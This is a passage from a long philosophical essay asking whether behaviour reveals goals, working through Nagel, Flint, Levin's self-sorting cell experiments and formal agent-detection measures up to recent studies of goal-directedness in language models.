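The bowl doesn't change shape when the marble moves, whereas the boiler comes on when the room cools. This difference remains even though a bowl of another shape would have exerted a different pull. The independence condition has to be applied with care, because whether a system meets it depends on which features we list as the system's parts, and Nagel gives no method for choosing them.

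Rule 254 fails for a slightly different reason. If we turn one cell white in a ring that has gone black, it turns black again at the next step, but no other cell does anything different to compensate.

A glider in the Game of Life fails much more clearly. It keeps its heading across an empty grid, and whether it could survive an obstacle is easy to check. As the mildest possible stand-in for a brush with debris, we can delete one cell, the topmost in the first of the shapes shown earlier:

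```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3
. . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   . . # .   . # # .   . # # .
# # # .   . # # .   . # # .   # . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .
```

At step 3 the glider has become a ring of six cells, which never changes or moves again. Nothing replaced the missing cell or compensated for its loss. The glider's steady course therefore depends on the space around it being empty as much as on the glider itself, and by Nagel's test the glider isn't directed toward a goal.

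These results match most people's intuitions, which counts in the account's favour. But the scrapheap with the bending strip of metal meets Nagel's conditions as easily as the thermostat does, since its strip and its heater can also vary independently. The conditions identify goal-directed behaviour, but not where the end came from, whether it belongs to the system or whether it matters to the system.

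### A target and its basin

Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, gave a modern version of the same idea in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of configurations (its target) from anywhere in a larger set (its basin of attraction), despite disturbances along the way. The target has to be smaller than the basin, since otherwise any system that wandered among its possible states would qualify.

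One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by improving a guess. A simple program of this sort replaces a guess *x* with the average of *x* and 2/*x*. Starting from 1, it goes to 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. If we stop it and change the guess to 10, it continues with 5.1, 2.75, 1.74, 1.44, 1.4145 and then 1.4142 again. A satellite in orbit is not an optimising system, because if something nudges it, it moves to a slightly different orbit and stays there.

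Unlike Nagel, Flint doesn't try to exclude the marble. He counts a ball in a valley as an optimising system, though a poor one, and distinguishes better ones by degree. One criterion is how many kinds of disturbance a system survives. Another is whether it divides into a part that optimises and a part that it acts on, as a thermostat and a room do but a ball and a valley don't. A third is whether a tiny change would give it a new target. Turning the dial does this for the thermostat, but changing the lowest point of a valley would require moving a lot of earth.

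Flint's definition avoids the argument about which parts can vary independently, but it includes any system that settles down, so even a marble would have a goal if the word meant only this. The definition works better for placing systems on a scale than for deciding which of them have goals. It also leaves open how to tell that a system is getting closer to its target, since it refers only to where the system starts and where it ends up.

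### Numbers that sort themselves

Sorting programs are a good test of these ideas because they are short and have no hidden parts. They have a single target, the list in order, and a very large basin, since even four numbers can start in 24 different orders. We can retarget a sorting program by reversing one comparison, so that it sorts from largest to smallest.

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) tested three sorting programs against a series of obstacles in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, which the Levin Lab lists as an article in the journal *Adaptive Behavior*. Michael Levin is a biologist at Tufts University who studies how bodies take shape, and the paper uses sorting as a model of how a tadpole's organs end up in the right order from head to tail. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin follow Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow in defining a goal as a state that a system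 can to some extent reach even when things get in its way.

An ordinary sorting program works through a list from outside. Zhang and colleagues gave each number its own copy of a rule instead, and let all 100 numbers, which they call cells, run at once. There were three rules:

- Under the bubble rule, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller than that neighbour, or with its right neighbour if it is larger.
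- Under the insertion rule, a cell swaps only to the left, and only once everything to its left is in order.
- Under the selection rule, a cell has a target position, which starts at the far left. If the cell there is larger, the two change places, however far apart they are. If it is smaller, the target moves one place to the right.

All three versions sorted the list. The bubble and insertion versions needed about as many swaps as the ordinary programs, while the selection version needed 11 times as many. If we count comparisons as well as swaps, the bubble and insertion versions used fewer steps than the ordinary ones.

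The obstacles were "frozen" cells, which stand for damaged ones. Some never start a swap, but other cells can move them. Others can't move at all. The rules don't provide for either kind of failure. Zhang and colleagues ran each condition 100 times and counted the errors left at the end, where an error is a cell smaller than the one on its left. Cells running their own rules always left fewer errors than the ordinary program did.

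We can explain several of the averages from the rules alone. Under the bubble rule, one frozen cell that others can move led to an average of 0 errors, because either of two cells can start each swap and only one can be frozen. If the frozen cell can't be moved at all, nothing can get past it, so each side sorts itself separately. The largest number on the left then ends up next to the frozen cell, and so does the smallest on the right, which usually makes two errors. The averages for one, two and three such cells were 1.91, 3.72 and 5.37, a little under two per frozen cell. Under the selection rule, cells can jump over the frozen one and line up in order around it, and one number out of place makes one error. The averages for this rule were 1.0, 1.96 and 2.91.

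With three frozen cells that other cells could move, the bubble rule left an average of 2.64 errors, but the rule as published allows at most two. Under that rule, two neighboring cells can stay in the wrong order only if both are frozen, and three frozen cells form at most two neighboring pairs. Either some runs ended early or the program differed from its description.

So the list does reach the same end despite some obstacles. In Nagel's terms, it is plastic and has a limited kind of persistence. But it tolerates a frozen cell because another cell can start the same swap, and no cell behaves differently because its neighbour has failed.

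### Delayed gratification

The most striking claim in the paper is that the programs can go backwards in order to get round an obstacle. It builds on a contrast that the psychologist William James drew in 1890. If a piece of wood separates a magnet from some iron, the magnet just presses against it. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he will go away from her for a while to find a way round. Zhang and colleagues call this ability delayed gratification. To measure it, they take the order that the list gains after a setback, subtract what it lost in the setback and divide the difference by the loss. (A caption in the paper leaves out the subtraction.)

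A random walk also backtracks sometimes. To show that the backtracking was not just random, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the score increased with the number of obstacles. Under the bubble rule, the average score rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. Under the insertion rule, it rose from 1.10 to 1.19. The selection rule showed no clear trend. The score also rose with the number of frozen cells in ordinary bubble and insertion sorting, where one program controls the whole list.

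Whether the list went backwards at all depends on how we measure its order, as a four-number example that isn't from the paper shows. Bubble sorting takes 3 4 1 2 to 1 2 3 4 in four swaps. The first column of figures counts the pairs that are in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. The second counts errors as the paper does, by comparing each number only with the one on its left:

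```
list       pairs out of order    errors between neighbours
3 4 1 2            4                        1
3 1 4 2            3                        2
3 1 2 4            2                        1
1 3 2 4            1                        1
1 2 3 4            0                        0
```

In the first swap, the 4 and the 1 change places. The number of pairs out of order falls from 4 to 3, because the swap corrects that pair and affects no other. But the number of errors between neighbours rises from one to two, since the 1 now follows the 3 and the 2 follows the 4. The program is therefore closer to its goal by the first measure and further from it by the second. If we treat everything after the first swap as one recovery, the list loses one unit of order and then gains two, so its delayed gratification score is (2 − 1)/1 = 1, even though the program met no obstacle.

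The same reasoning applies to every list. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order leaves the relative order of every other pair unchanged, so the number of pairs out of order falls by exactly one. The bubble and insertion rules allow only this kind of swap. If swaps happen one at a time, that number never rises in either program, with or without frozen cells.

Both measures reach zero only when the whole list is in order, but they can differ on whether a step along the way is progress. Zhang and colleagues have shown that, by their measure, a list under the bubble or insertion rule gains more order for each unit it loses when some cells are frozen. The obstacles do have this effect, but it would show that the program was going round them only if we had some reason to measure its progress by errors between neighbours. We can't find that reason in the program, because it contains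 neither count. A marble that rolls past the bottom of its bowl and up the other side also moves away from its resting place before returning to it.

If someone blocked Romeo's first way round the wall, he would try a second, like the husband with the wine in Dennett's story. A bubble cell next to an immovable cell stays there, rather like the magnet.

The programs Zhang and colleagues describe do use feedback, but only locally. Each cell keeps comparing itself with others, and the result determines what it does next, though no cell gets any information about the order of the whole list. If we exchanged two numbers halfway through a run, the cells would respond to the new order. Zhang and colleagues stress that their rules never check whether a swap worked, and they call the rules "purely open-loop with no feedback". That description is too strict, and it would mean that the programs don't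 meet the 1943 standard for teleological behaviour.

### Cells of a kind

Since every cell runs its own rule, Zhang and colleagues could mix rules in one list. They assigned the rules at random, so about half of neighbouring pairs had the same rule at the start. The mixed lists still ended up sorted, and about half of neighbouring pairs again had the same rule, because a cell's number is unrelated to its rule. During sorting, however, cells with the same rule tended to cluster, although no cell can detect another's rule.

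For comparison, the team ran lists in which the two supposed types followed the same rule. These are the highest shares of matching neighbours during a run:

```
mixture                    two rules    one rule (control)
bubble and selection         0.72             0.65
bubble and insertion         0.65             0.61
selection and insertion      0.69             0.57
```

The controls are well above 0.5, probably because they too are peak values of a quantity that fluctuates by chance. The effect of mixing rules is therefore the difference between the columns, which ranges from 0.04 to 0.12. Zhang and colleagues report that these differences are statistically significant. A mixture of all three rules peaked at 0.62.

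Their first explanation was that some cells sort faster than others. A list of selection cells takes about 1,100 swaps to sort itself, against about 2,450 for bubble cells and 2,480 for insertion cells. In a mixed list, the faster cells would reach their part of the list first and stay together until the slower ones arrived and separated them.

To test this, the team used the numbers 1 to 10 with ten copies of each. If a fast 5 arrives before a slow 5, it can now keep its place, since either order is correct. Clusters that came from a difference in speed should then survive to the end of the run. They did survive in the two mixtures that included selection cells. In the mixture of bubble and insertion cells, which are about equally fast, clustering peaked early. Zhang and colleagues conclude that speed can explain the result. It may not explain all of it, since bubble and insertion cells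 clustered slightly more than their control in the original experiment.

The paper also says that clustering rose higher once repeated numbers no longer forced the clusters apart. This is barely true of selection and insertion cells, which ended at about 0.70 after an earlier peak of 0.69. It isn't true of bubble and selection cells, which ended below their earlier peak of 0.72. The paper gives their final value as 0.65 in one place and 0.69 in another.

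In another experiment, half the cells sorted upwards and the other half downwards. The lists settled into stable states with 38 to 74 per cent of their cells in ascending order, depending on the mixture. No cell was following a rule for reaching any of these states, which occurred where the two tendencies balanced. A system can therefore settle reliably into an end state that nothing in it was working towards.

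### Hidden motivations?

Levin draws a much bolder conclusion from these results in *Intrinsic motivation in evolved, engineered, and hybrid systems*, a talk at the Oxford Robotics Institute. He says that even bubble sort has new abilities and "novel Goal states" that standard theories of computation don't predict. He calls the clustering a "side quest", which the algorithm neither requires nor prevents. *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, from his newsletter, cites the sorting paper as evidence that even simple systems have goals and intrinsic motivations that are not in the algorithm in any conventional way. He attributes such patterns to a "Platonic space" of forms, and compares them to mathematical truths, which hold whatever the laws of physics are.

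Some of the disagreement is about what "motivation" means. In the talk, Levin defines motivations as large-scale causes of behaviour. By that definition, a difference in speed or the slope of a hill could be a motivation. But if a system has a motivation only when an end matters to it, the experiment gives no evidence either way about whether the cells have motivations, and can at most show that their behaviour is goal-directed.

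Levin is right that nobody wrote the clustering into the rules. This makes it an unintended effect, which is common in programs. Zhang and colleagues go further and suggest that such behaviour may "aim for a specific parameter value", such as a share of 0.69. But a quantity can peak at a particular value without aiming for it. For example, a thrown ball reaches a maximum height that we can calculate from the speed of the throw.

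In the recorded discussion *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, Levin asks whether clustering could be a "hidden motivation" and suggests that cells may be better off beside their own kind because such neighbours are more predictable. Friston, a neuroscientist known for a mathematical theory of self-organising systems, finds the idea sensible and says his theory would permit a description in which each number makes inferences about its neighbours. But he calls his view of such descriptions deflationary. The mathematics describes what a self-organising system does, and it acquires a teleology "in conversation, but only in conversation." He compares this to talk of planets attracting one another.

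Friston also proposes looking for an energy function, a quantity that is lowest when the list is in order. He suggests that it might be as simple as the sum of the squared differences between neighbours. For 3 4 1 2 this sum is 1 + 9 + 1 = 11, and after the first swap it is 4 + 9 + 4 = 17, so by this measure too the program would begin by moving away from sorted order. The sum is also the same for 4 3 2 1 as for 1 2 3 4, so it doesn't distinguish descending from ascending order. The number of pairs out of order is a better measure, because it falls with every swap and differs between those two lists. But once we have found a quantity that always falls, we have described bubble sorting in the same way as we described the thrown ball, by something that it makes small.

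Critics have focused on the change from one program to many. Brett Hall (2026) attacked the sorting work in *Ep 259* of his podcast ToKCast, under the title "Bait and Switch". Vladiim, a forum user whom Hall persuaded, summarises the complaint in *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*. Once every number follows its own rule, the argument goes, we are studying a system of many interacting parts rather than the familiar sorting algorithm, and Conway and Wolfram showed long ago that such systems produce unexpected patterns.

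This is a good objection to saying that bubble sort itself clusters, because ordinary bubble sort has no separate cells that could follow different rules. It is weaker against the claim about delayed gratification, because by the paper's measure the ordinary programs backtracked too. Zhang and colleagues are open about the change, which they made to bring the model closer to living tissue.

Levin has better evidence from his own field. In the talk he describes tadpoles whose faces his laboratory had scrambled, with eyes on the back of the head and the mouth off to one side. They still grew into largely normal frogs. If each organ had moved its usual distance in its usual direction, the frogs' faces would have been scrambled too. Instead the organs took unusual paths and stopped when they reached the right arrangement. Levin contrasts this with open-loop processes, in which local rules run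 and produce something complicated. The tadpoles' development combines the plasticity and persistence that Nagel described, which is good evidence of goal-directed behaviour, whatever we think about motivation.

The clusters do much worse on a similar test, and we can work out the result without running the program. Suppose a finished list has repeated numbers, with several selection 5s grouped together beside several bubble 5s. If we exchange one of each, both clusters contain a cell of the other type. The numbers are still in order, so no cell swaps, and the clusters stay broken. If we instead exchange a 5 and a 7 in a list of bubble cells that are still running, the cells swap until the list is in order again.

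## Can a goal be detected from behaviour?

We already had an end state in mind for the sorting cells, so we could check whether they restored their order. With an unfamiliar program, we would have to work out from its behaviour whether it had a goal and, if so, which one. Since about 2000, computer scientists have tried to turn this into a calculation. The main obstacle is that any behaviour, even a rock's, fits some goal.

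### The reward that fits everything

Programmers who train a system by trial and error usually express its goal as a reward, a number for each action it might take in each situation. If π is the system's way of choosing actions, we can define a reward that is 1 whenever the system does what π would do in that situation, and 0 otherwise. Following π always gets the full reward, so nothing could do better. In the same way, a rock that lies still perfectly maximises the reward for lying still, and each cell in rule 30 perfectly maximises the reward for obeying rule 30.

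The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described an even simpler case in a 2000 paper on inferring rewards from behaviour. If every action earns a reward of 0, no action is better than any other, so whatever the system does is optimal. They therefore looked for rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

Their method assumed that the system acts optimally. People don't, and neither does Shannon's program, which can't search to the end of a game. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, allow for mistakes by splitting behaviour into two unknowns. One is the reward, and the other is a planner, the procedure that turns a reward into actions with whatever skill or error it has. Here are four such pairs for Shannon's program:

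```
reward for                        planner
winning                           search, then play the best move for that end
losing                            search, then play the worst move for that end
making this program's moves       take whatever pays most at once
nothing                           ignore the reward and play as this program plays
```

All four pairs predict every move the program will ever make. Watching more games can't help us choose between them, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that we know what the system would do in every situation.

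Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest pair doesn't help in any programming language where a few basic steps are short. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. We can compute the behaviour from any pair that fits it, then build the last two pairs in the table from the behaviour with a few extra lines of code, so their programs are never much longer than the simplest pair's. Reversing both a reward and its planner also takes very little code, so "wants to lose and is terrible at it" is about as simple as "wants to win and is good at it".

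Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would find sensible for a human being is much more complex than the empty ones, because it would have to include exact details of our biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The conjecture seems doubtful for Shannon's program. Its code consists largely of a scoring formula and a search, so the sensible pair is about as short as the program itself. Even for this program, we can't use simplicity to tell the sensible pair from its mirror image.

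Nobody seriously thinks the program is trying to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how competent they are, and that we can't learn these assumptions from observation alone. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want money and believe, based on the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. We could work out which from the instructions she follows, if we knew what each quantity in them stood for.

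### One order in 120

In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed a measure, called optimization power, of how strongly a process steers towards a given candidate goal. We rank the possible outcomes from best to worst by that goal, count those at least as good as the one that occurred, and divide by the total. A small fraction means that an outcome picked at random would rarely be as good. The base-2 logarithm of the inverse of this fraction gives a score in bits.

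Five different items have 5! = 120 possible orders, which we can rank by how many pairs are the wrong way round. A sorting program reaches the best order, so it scores log₂ 120, or 6.9 bits. Suppose another program always leaves one neighbouring pair swapped. Four orders have exactly one pair the wrong way round, and only the sorted order is better, so this program reaches one of the top five and scores log₂ (120/5), or 4.6 bits.

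A third program always prints the items in the order 3 1 5 2 4. If we take that order as the preferred one, this program scores 6.9 bits too. If we choose the ranking after seeing the result, we can make any program look powerful.

We could subtract from the score the number of bits needed to state the preference. Specifying one jumbled order of five items takes 6.9 bits, which cancels the score exactly. For 100 items, a perfect score is about 525 bits and a jumbled order still takes about 525 bits to state, but "smallest first" takes no more than it did for five. This gives us a reason to credit the sorting program with a goal, though the reason is weak when the list is short.

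### Agent or device?

A similar comparison can help to decide whether a system has a goal at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set two kinds of explanation against each other. A device explanation is a rule for reacting to each input. An agent explanation is a goal, from which we work out the actions that would serve it. If we consider the two kinds equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule

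P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the average probability of the observed behaviour across all agent explanations, and D is the same average across all device explanations. If a kind of explanation could have fitted almost any behaviour, its probability is divided among many possible behaviours, so its average for the observed one is low.

Orseau and colleagues tried to detect goals in the behaviour of a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent heads for one of the balloons and makes mistakes at some unknown rate. A device reacts only to what is directly in front of it and to its own last move. Six kinds of thing can be in front of it, and its last move can be any of four, so a device is a table with 24 entries, each of which is one of four moves. There are about 280 trillion possible tables, before allowing for errors.

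Suppose the triangle has just moved right, then moves right six more times through empty cells, straight towards a balloon. For an agent whose goal is to reach the balloon, the probability of making six best moves in a row, averaged over all error rates, is 1/7. There are four possible goals, so this adds 1/28 to A. A device would have to use the same table entry six times and make the same move each time, which has an average probability of 1/84. If we ignore the other three goals, the probability that the triangle is an agent is (1/28) / (1/28 + 1/84), or 3/4.

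A glider that happened to be heading for something would get the same result, because the device explanations in this experiment include no short rule such as "keep going". If we added one and gave it a reasonable share of the probability, the straight line would count as evidence for a device. The answer therefore depends on both the behaviour and the explanations we allow.

Longer runs gave more sensible results. When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, a device was more than 200 million times as probable as an agent. When it took the shortest route to the magenta balloon, an agent was over 900 times as probable as a device. A clumsy trip to the blue balloon took 66 steps instead of 36 but still counted as an agent's, because that balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions. Neither kind of explanation predicted random movement well, but the device explanations did slightly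 better, so a randomly moving triangle was rated 92 per cent likely to be a device.

Orseau and colleagues consider a thermostat a borderline agent, because the mechanical description "heat when it is cold" is about as short as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". They consider the network that proposes AlphaGo's moves a much clearer agent. It only reacts to the board, without looking ahead, but describing it mechanically would take a huge list of numbers, while its goal is just to win at Go. Rule 30 is at the other extreme. Its rule can be written in eight binary digits and predicts every cell, and nobody has suggested a goal that does as well.

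Shannon's chess program is harder to classify because its own code is a fairly short device explanation. If we compare explanations only by length, an agent explanation can never be much shorter than the best device explanation, since we can always write a device that works out what a given goal requires, and this adds only a fixed amount to the length. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest also counting computing time. The result for Shannon's program then depends on how we weigh length against time, which Dennett's account also left open.

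### If the heater cooled the room

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object to tests that consider only what a system actually does, because a rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe perfectly by accident. They also point out that a system with only two possible actions may behave so simply that attributing a goal to it could not shorten the description of its behaviour. They propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock does not meet this definition, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

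The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips to the side it didn't choose with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

Now suppose we put the cheese on the right only one time in ten and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two probabilities swap, so a mouse that is after the cheese will start to choose left. It should also choose left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four.

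A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goals from its means of reaching them. If we hand out the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, and changes in the ice no longer affect its choices, then the mouse cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a series of such experiments can correctly identify a system's decisions and goals. They assume, among other things, that an agent responds to every change in the best possible way, which few real animals or programs do.

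A thermostat can compensate for a cold draught, but it fails this test. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Rule 30 also fails on its own. It would probably pass together with the people who used it for random numbers, since they would presumably have picked another rule if its output had been too regular. However, a goal found by including the makers is only an assigned purpose.

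Whether Shannon's chess program adjusts to a change in the rules depends on how we make the change. Suppose we decide that pawns may capture straight ahead. If we just start playing that way, the program goes on searching by the old rules. If we also edit the code that lists the legal moves, its next search includes the new captures, with no change to the scoring formula. One could describe this edit as informing the program of a change in its world, or as replacing it with a different program.

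A trained network usually has no separate list of rules to edit. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished network, which no longer adapts. This matters if nobody can repeat the training. Suppose a program learned in a world where the cheese was nearly always on the right, and its finished policy is "go right". We could retrain it with the cheese on the left to find out whether the training had rewarded reaching the cheese or reaching the right-hand square. Without retraining, we can move the cheese and see that the program still goes right, but its behaviour doesn't show which of the two was rewarded.

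### Better than a coin toss

The causal test says only whether a system is an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a measure of degree instead. They suppose that a system pursues a certain goal with a certain level of skill, and assume as little else as possible about it. This leads to a formula for the probability of each action *a*:

P(a) = e^(β·U(a)) / (the sum of e^(β·U) over all available actions)

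U(a) is how well action a is expected to serve the goal, and β represents skill. With β = 0, all actions are equally likely, and with a very large β, the system almost always takes the best one. We choose the β that best predicts the observed behaviour. The score is the average log probability of the system's actions under this β, minus the same average under random guessing.

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives "towards" a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a coin toss it is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A rock that can only lie still scores 0, since there is nothing to predict.

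MacDermott and colleagues let us define a goal in terms of results rather than actions, to exclude the reward that fits any behaviour. The mouse's goal then depends on whether it gets the cheese, whichever way it has to go. They also prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect.

Suppose a thermostat finds the room cold half the time, and we take its goal to be a comfortable room a few minutes later. It takes the better of two actions every time, so it scores 0.69 per decision, like the perfect mouse. If it is wired backwards, it takes the worse action every time and scores 0.69 again, but with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues defend the equal score by arguing that such consistent failure is no accident either, though they mention that the score for failure could be given a minus sign.

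A chess program can score higher because it has more actions to choose from. With 30 legal moves, the maximum score is ln 30, or 3.4. If the goal of winning narrows the choice to three equally good moves and the program always plays one of them, it scores ln 10, or 2.3. That equals 3.3 bits, which is also how much knowing the goal shortened the record of each move in the earlier discussion of Dennett.

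For rule 30, we have to decide what a cell might be trying to do. Suppose the colours in one row are coin flips, and a cell "chooses" its next colour to make its right-hand neighbour black one step later. The colour that serves this goal depends on the cell's present colour and on cells further right, but never on the cell to its left. Under rule 30, though, changing the left-hand cell's colour always changes the cell's next colour, so the goal predicts the cell's choice no better than a coin toss, and the score is 0. But if we let the goal depend on the cell's next colour and the three present colours that determine it, we can choose "obey rule 30" as the goal, and the score rises to 0.69.

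MacDermott and colleagues accept that the score depends heavily on the variables we choose. They regard it as a measure of the evidence those variables provide. A low score therefore doesn't show that a system has no goal, because we may have looked at the wrong results.

They also tested the measure in a small simulated world, where a walker has to reach a corner while the wind pushes it towards a cliff. The score approached 0 as they made the walker's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even for walkers that always made the best move. More ways of walking lead to a larger target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the walker was aiming for it.

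### A thermostat with consistent beliefs

We could check whether a system's internal states make sense as beliefs, instead of measuring how well a goal predicts its behaviour. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) does this for machines with inputs, internal states and outputs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which part of the world is hidden from the decision-maker. An interpretation map assigns each internal state a set of probabilities about the hidden part. After every input, the machine must move to a state whose probabilities are those Bayes' rule requires. To count as an agent, it must also take the best action, given those probabilities and some reward.

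Suppose a thermostat has only two states, "strip bent" and "strip straight", which we interpret as certainty that the room is cold and certainty that it is warm, respectively. If the sensor is reliable, each new reading leads to the right belief. Suppose also that heating usually warms a cold room, which otherwise tends to stay cold, but makes no difference to a warm one. If the reward is for a warm room, with a small penalty for using fuel, the best policy is to heat only when the strip is bent, which is what the thermostat does.

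Some interpretations of a thermostat's state as a belief about the room fail. One assumes that the room's temperature never changes, that cold and warm are equally likely at the start, and that the sensor is right 80 per cent of the time. Under these assumptions, one cold reading should make it 80 per cent likely that the room is cold, and a second should raise that to 94 per cent. The thermostat is in the same state after each reading, so it can't represent both beliefs.

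But the reward could instead be for a cold room, with the thermostat "believing" that a cold room will probably warm up unless the heater is on. If everything else stays as in the successful interpretation, the best policy is again to heat only when the strip is bent. A thermostat that wants warmth and understands heaters therefore has the same internal states as one that wants cold and believes heaters keep rooms cold. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image again. Biehl and Virgo can't exclude it, because they require beliefs to be consistent but not correct.

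For the same reason, a thermostat wired backwards is still interpreted as an agent that wants a warm room, but one with a false belief about what its switch does. In Kenton and colleagues' test, the thermostat wasn't an agent even when it was wired correctly.

Shannon's program sometimes blunders, so it does not always meet the requirement to take the best action. We could reward it for whichever move its search rates highest, but that is close to rewarding it for doing what it does. Rule 30 is easy to interpret trivially, because every action is the best one if the reward never varies. Interpretation maps are more useful for ruling out particular beliefs than for deciding whether a system has any. A later paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), instead interprets only a system's observable behaviour, not its internal states.

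### Who draws the boundary?

Someone has to define the system before applying any of these tests. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with inputs and outputs, and Biehl and Virgo assume a machine already separated from the rest of the world. The tests by Kenton and colleagues and by MacDermott and colleagues require a list of variables. Even for a thermostat, the causal test gives a different answer if we include the designers.

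Cellular automata make the problem more obvious. The cells in a glider follow the same rule as the dead cells around it, and the glider consists of different cells at each step. We could treat the five live cells as the system, or include the neighbouring dead cells, which affect the glider's next state. We then have to decide what the system's inputs and actions are, since Conway's rule defines neither.

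The goal we find also depends on which variables we include in the model. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if we leave out the true goal, the test will identify something that leads to it as the goal. If we left out the cheese, for example, we would conclude that the mouse wanted to be in the right-hand square.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), David Abel and colleagues argue that any system counts as an agent only relative to a reference frame, a set of arbitrary commitments that an observer has to make first. One commitment is where to draw the system's boundary. Another is which causal variables to use. With one reasonable choice of variables, an action may start inside the system, and with another it may be only a link in a longer chain. For example, we could say that the thermostat turned on the heating, or that the cold weather did so through the thermostat. Abel and colleagues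 claim that four key properties of agency all depend on a frame.

The comparison with physics suggests that this needn't make agency subjective. A passenger on a moving train has a speed of zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and neither figure is a matter of opinion. Similarly, the thermostat alone would not adapt to a reversed heater, but the thermostat together with its designers would. People who adopt the same frame and do the experiment should get the same result. In contrast, the students who watched Heider and Simmel's reversed film saw the same movements but disagreed about who was chasing whom.

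The comparison with physics is limited, because physicists have exact formulas for converting measurements from one frame to another, and some quantities, such as electric charge, are the same in every frame. Nothing comparable seems to exist for agency. Still, some frames for agency are clearly worse than others. We can reject a frame in which "obey rule 30" counts as a goal, because obeying any other rule would count as a goal in the same way. A chess program looks goal-directed in many of the remaining frames, and rule 30 in few if any. These two cases are therefore fairly clear, and the choice of frame matters most for things like thermostats.

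If an observer chooses the boundary and the variables, the goal seems to belong partly to the observer's description, which is a bigger problem for the idea that a system has a goal of its own. To avoid this, we would need something about the system itself that favoured one boundary over the others, and none of these tests checks for that.

### Measurements on language models

Language models run on ordinary computers, and researchers have begun to measure how goal-directed the models are. The choice of variables matters here too. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative, because that text is the model's own action.

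Tom Everitt, who worked on the causal and maximum-entropy tests, tried another approach with colleagues in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They define goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its abilities to pursue a given goal. A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, so its results have to be compared with what it is capable of. For example, if a model can multiply correctly when that is the whole task but guesses at the products during a longer one, the resulting drop in performance counts against its goal-directedness.

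Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks that require several abilities at once. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, meaning they didn't make full use of their abilities.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with an examination of the model's internal activity. The researchers changed an agent's surroundings without making the task easier or harder, and its behaviour remained goal-directed. It also handled tasks that required it to reach an intermediate goal first. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The researchers then used probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to test whether the agent's activity contained information about the goal before and after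 it reasoned about what to do. Such probes could help distinguish between two goals that lead to the same actions, which a purely behavioural test cannot do.

The causal test may also be easier to run on language models than on other trained networks. Without retraining a model, we can tell it that a command which used to save a file now deletes it, and see whether it stops using the command. If it does, it is taking the effects of its actions into account. But we would have given it the task of saving the file, so we wouldn't learn from the experiment whether it had any goal before we asked.

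## Does natural selection give a system goals of its own?

Many philosophers and biologists think a gut bacterium differs in kind from a thermostat or a language model because we can test whether it has a task without anyone first giving it one. Natural selection explains why the bacterium's parts are there, and the explanation depends on what those parts do. If that is enough for a purpose, bacteria had purposes long before there were people to describe them.

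Suppose one bacterium in a million has a receptor molecule that detects sugar. The receptor leads it to food, so carriers leave 10 per cent more offspring per generation than the rest, and the offspring inherit the receptor. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. After about 290 generations, only one bacterium in a million lacks the receptor. A bacterium picked at random now almost certainly has one, partly because earlier receptors led their carriers to food. In the cellular automaton rule 30, by contrast, a cell turns black because of the colours of three cells in the row before, and the effects of its turning black play no part in the explanation.

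The metal strip in a thermostat is also there because of what it does, but an engineer had to foresee that result, whereas selection can produce the receptor without foresight.

### Built by selection, or running it

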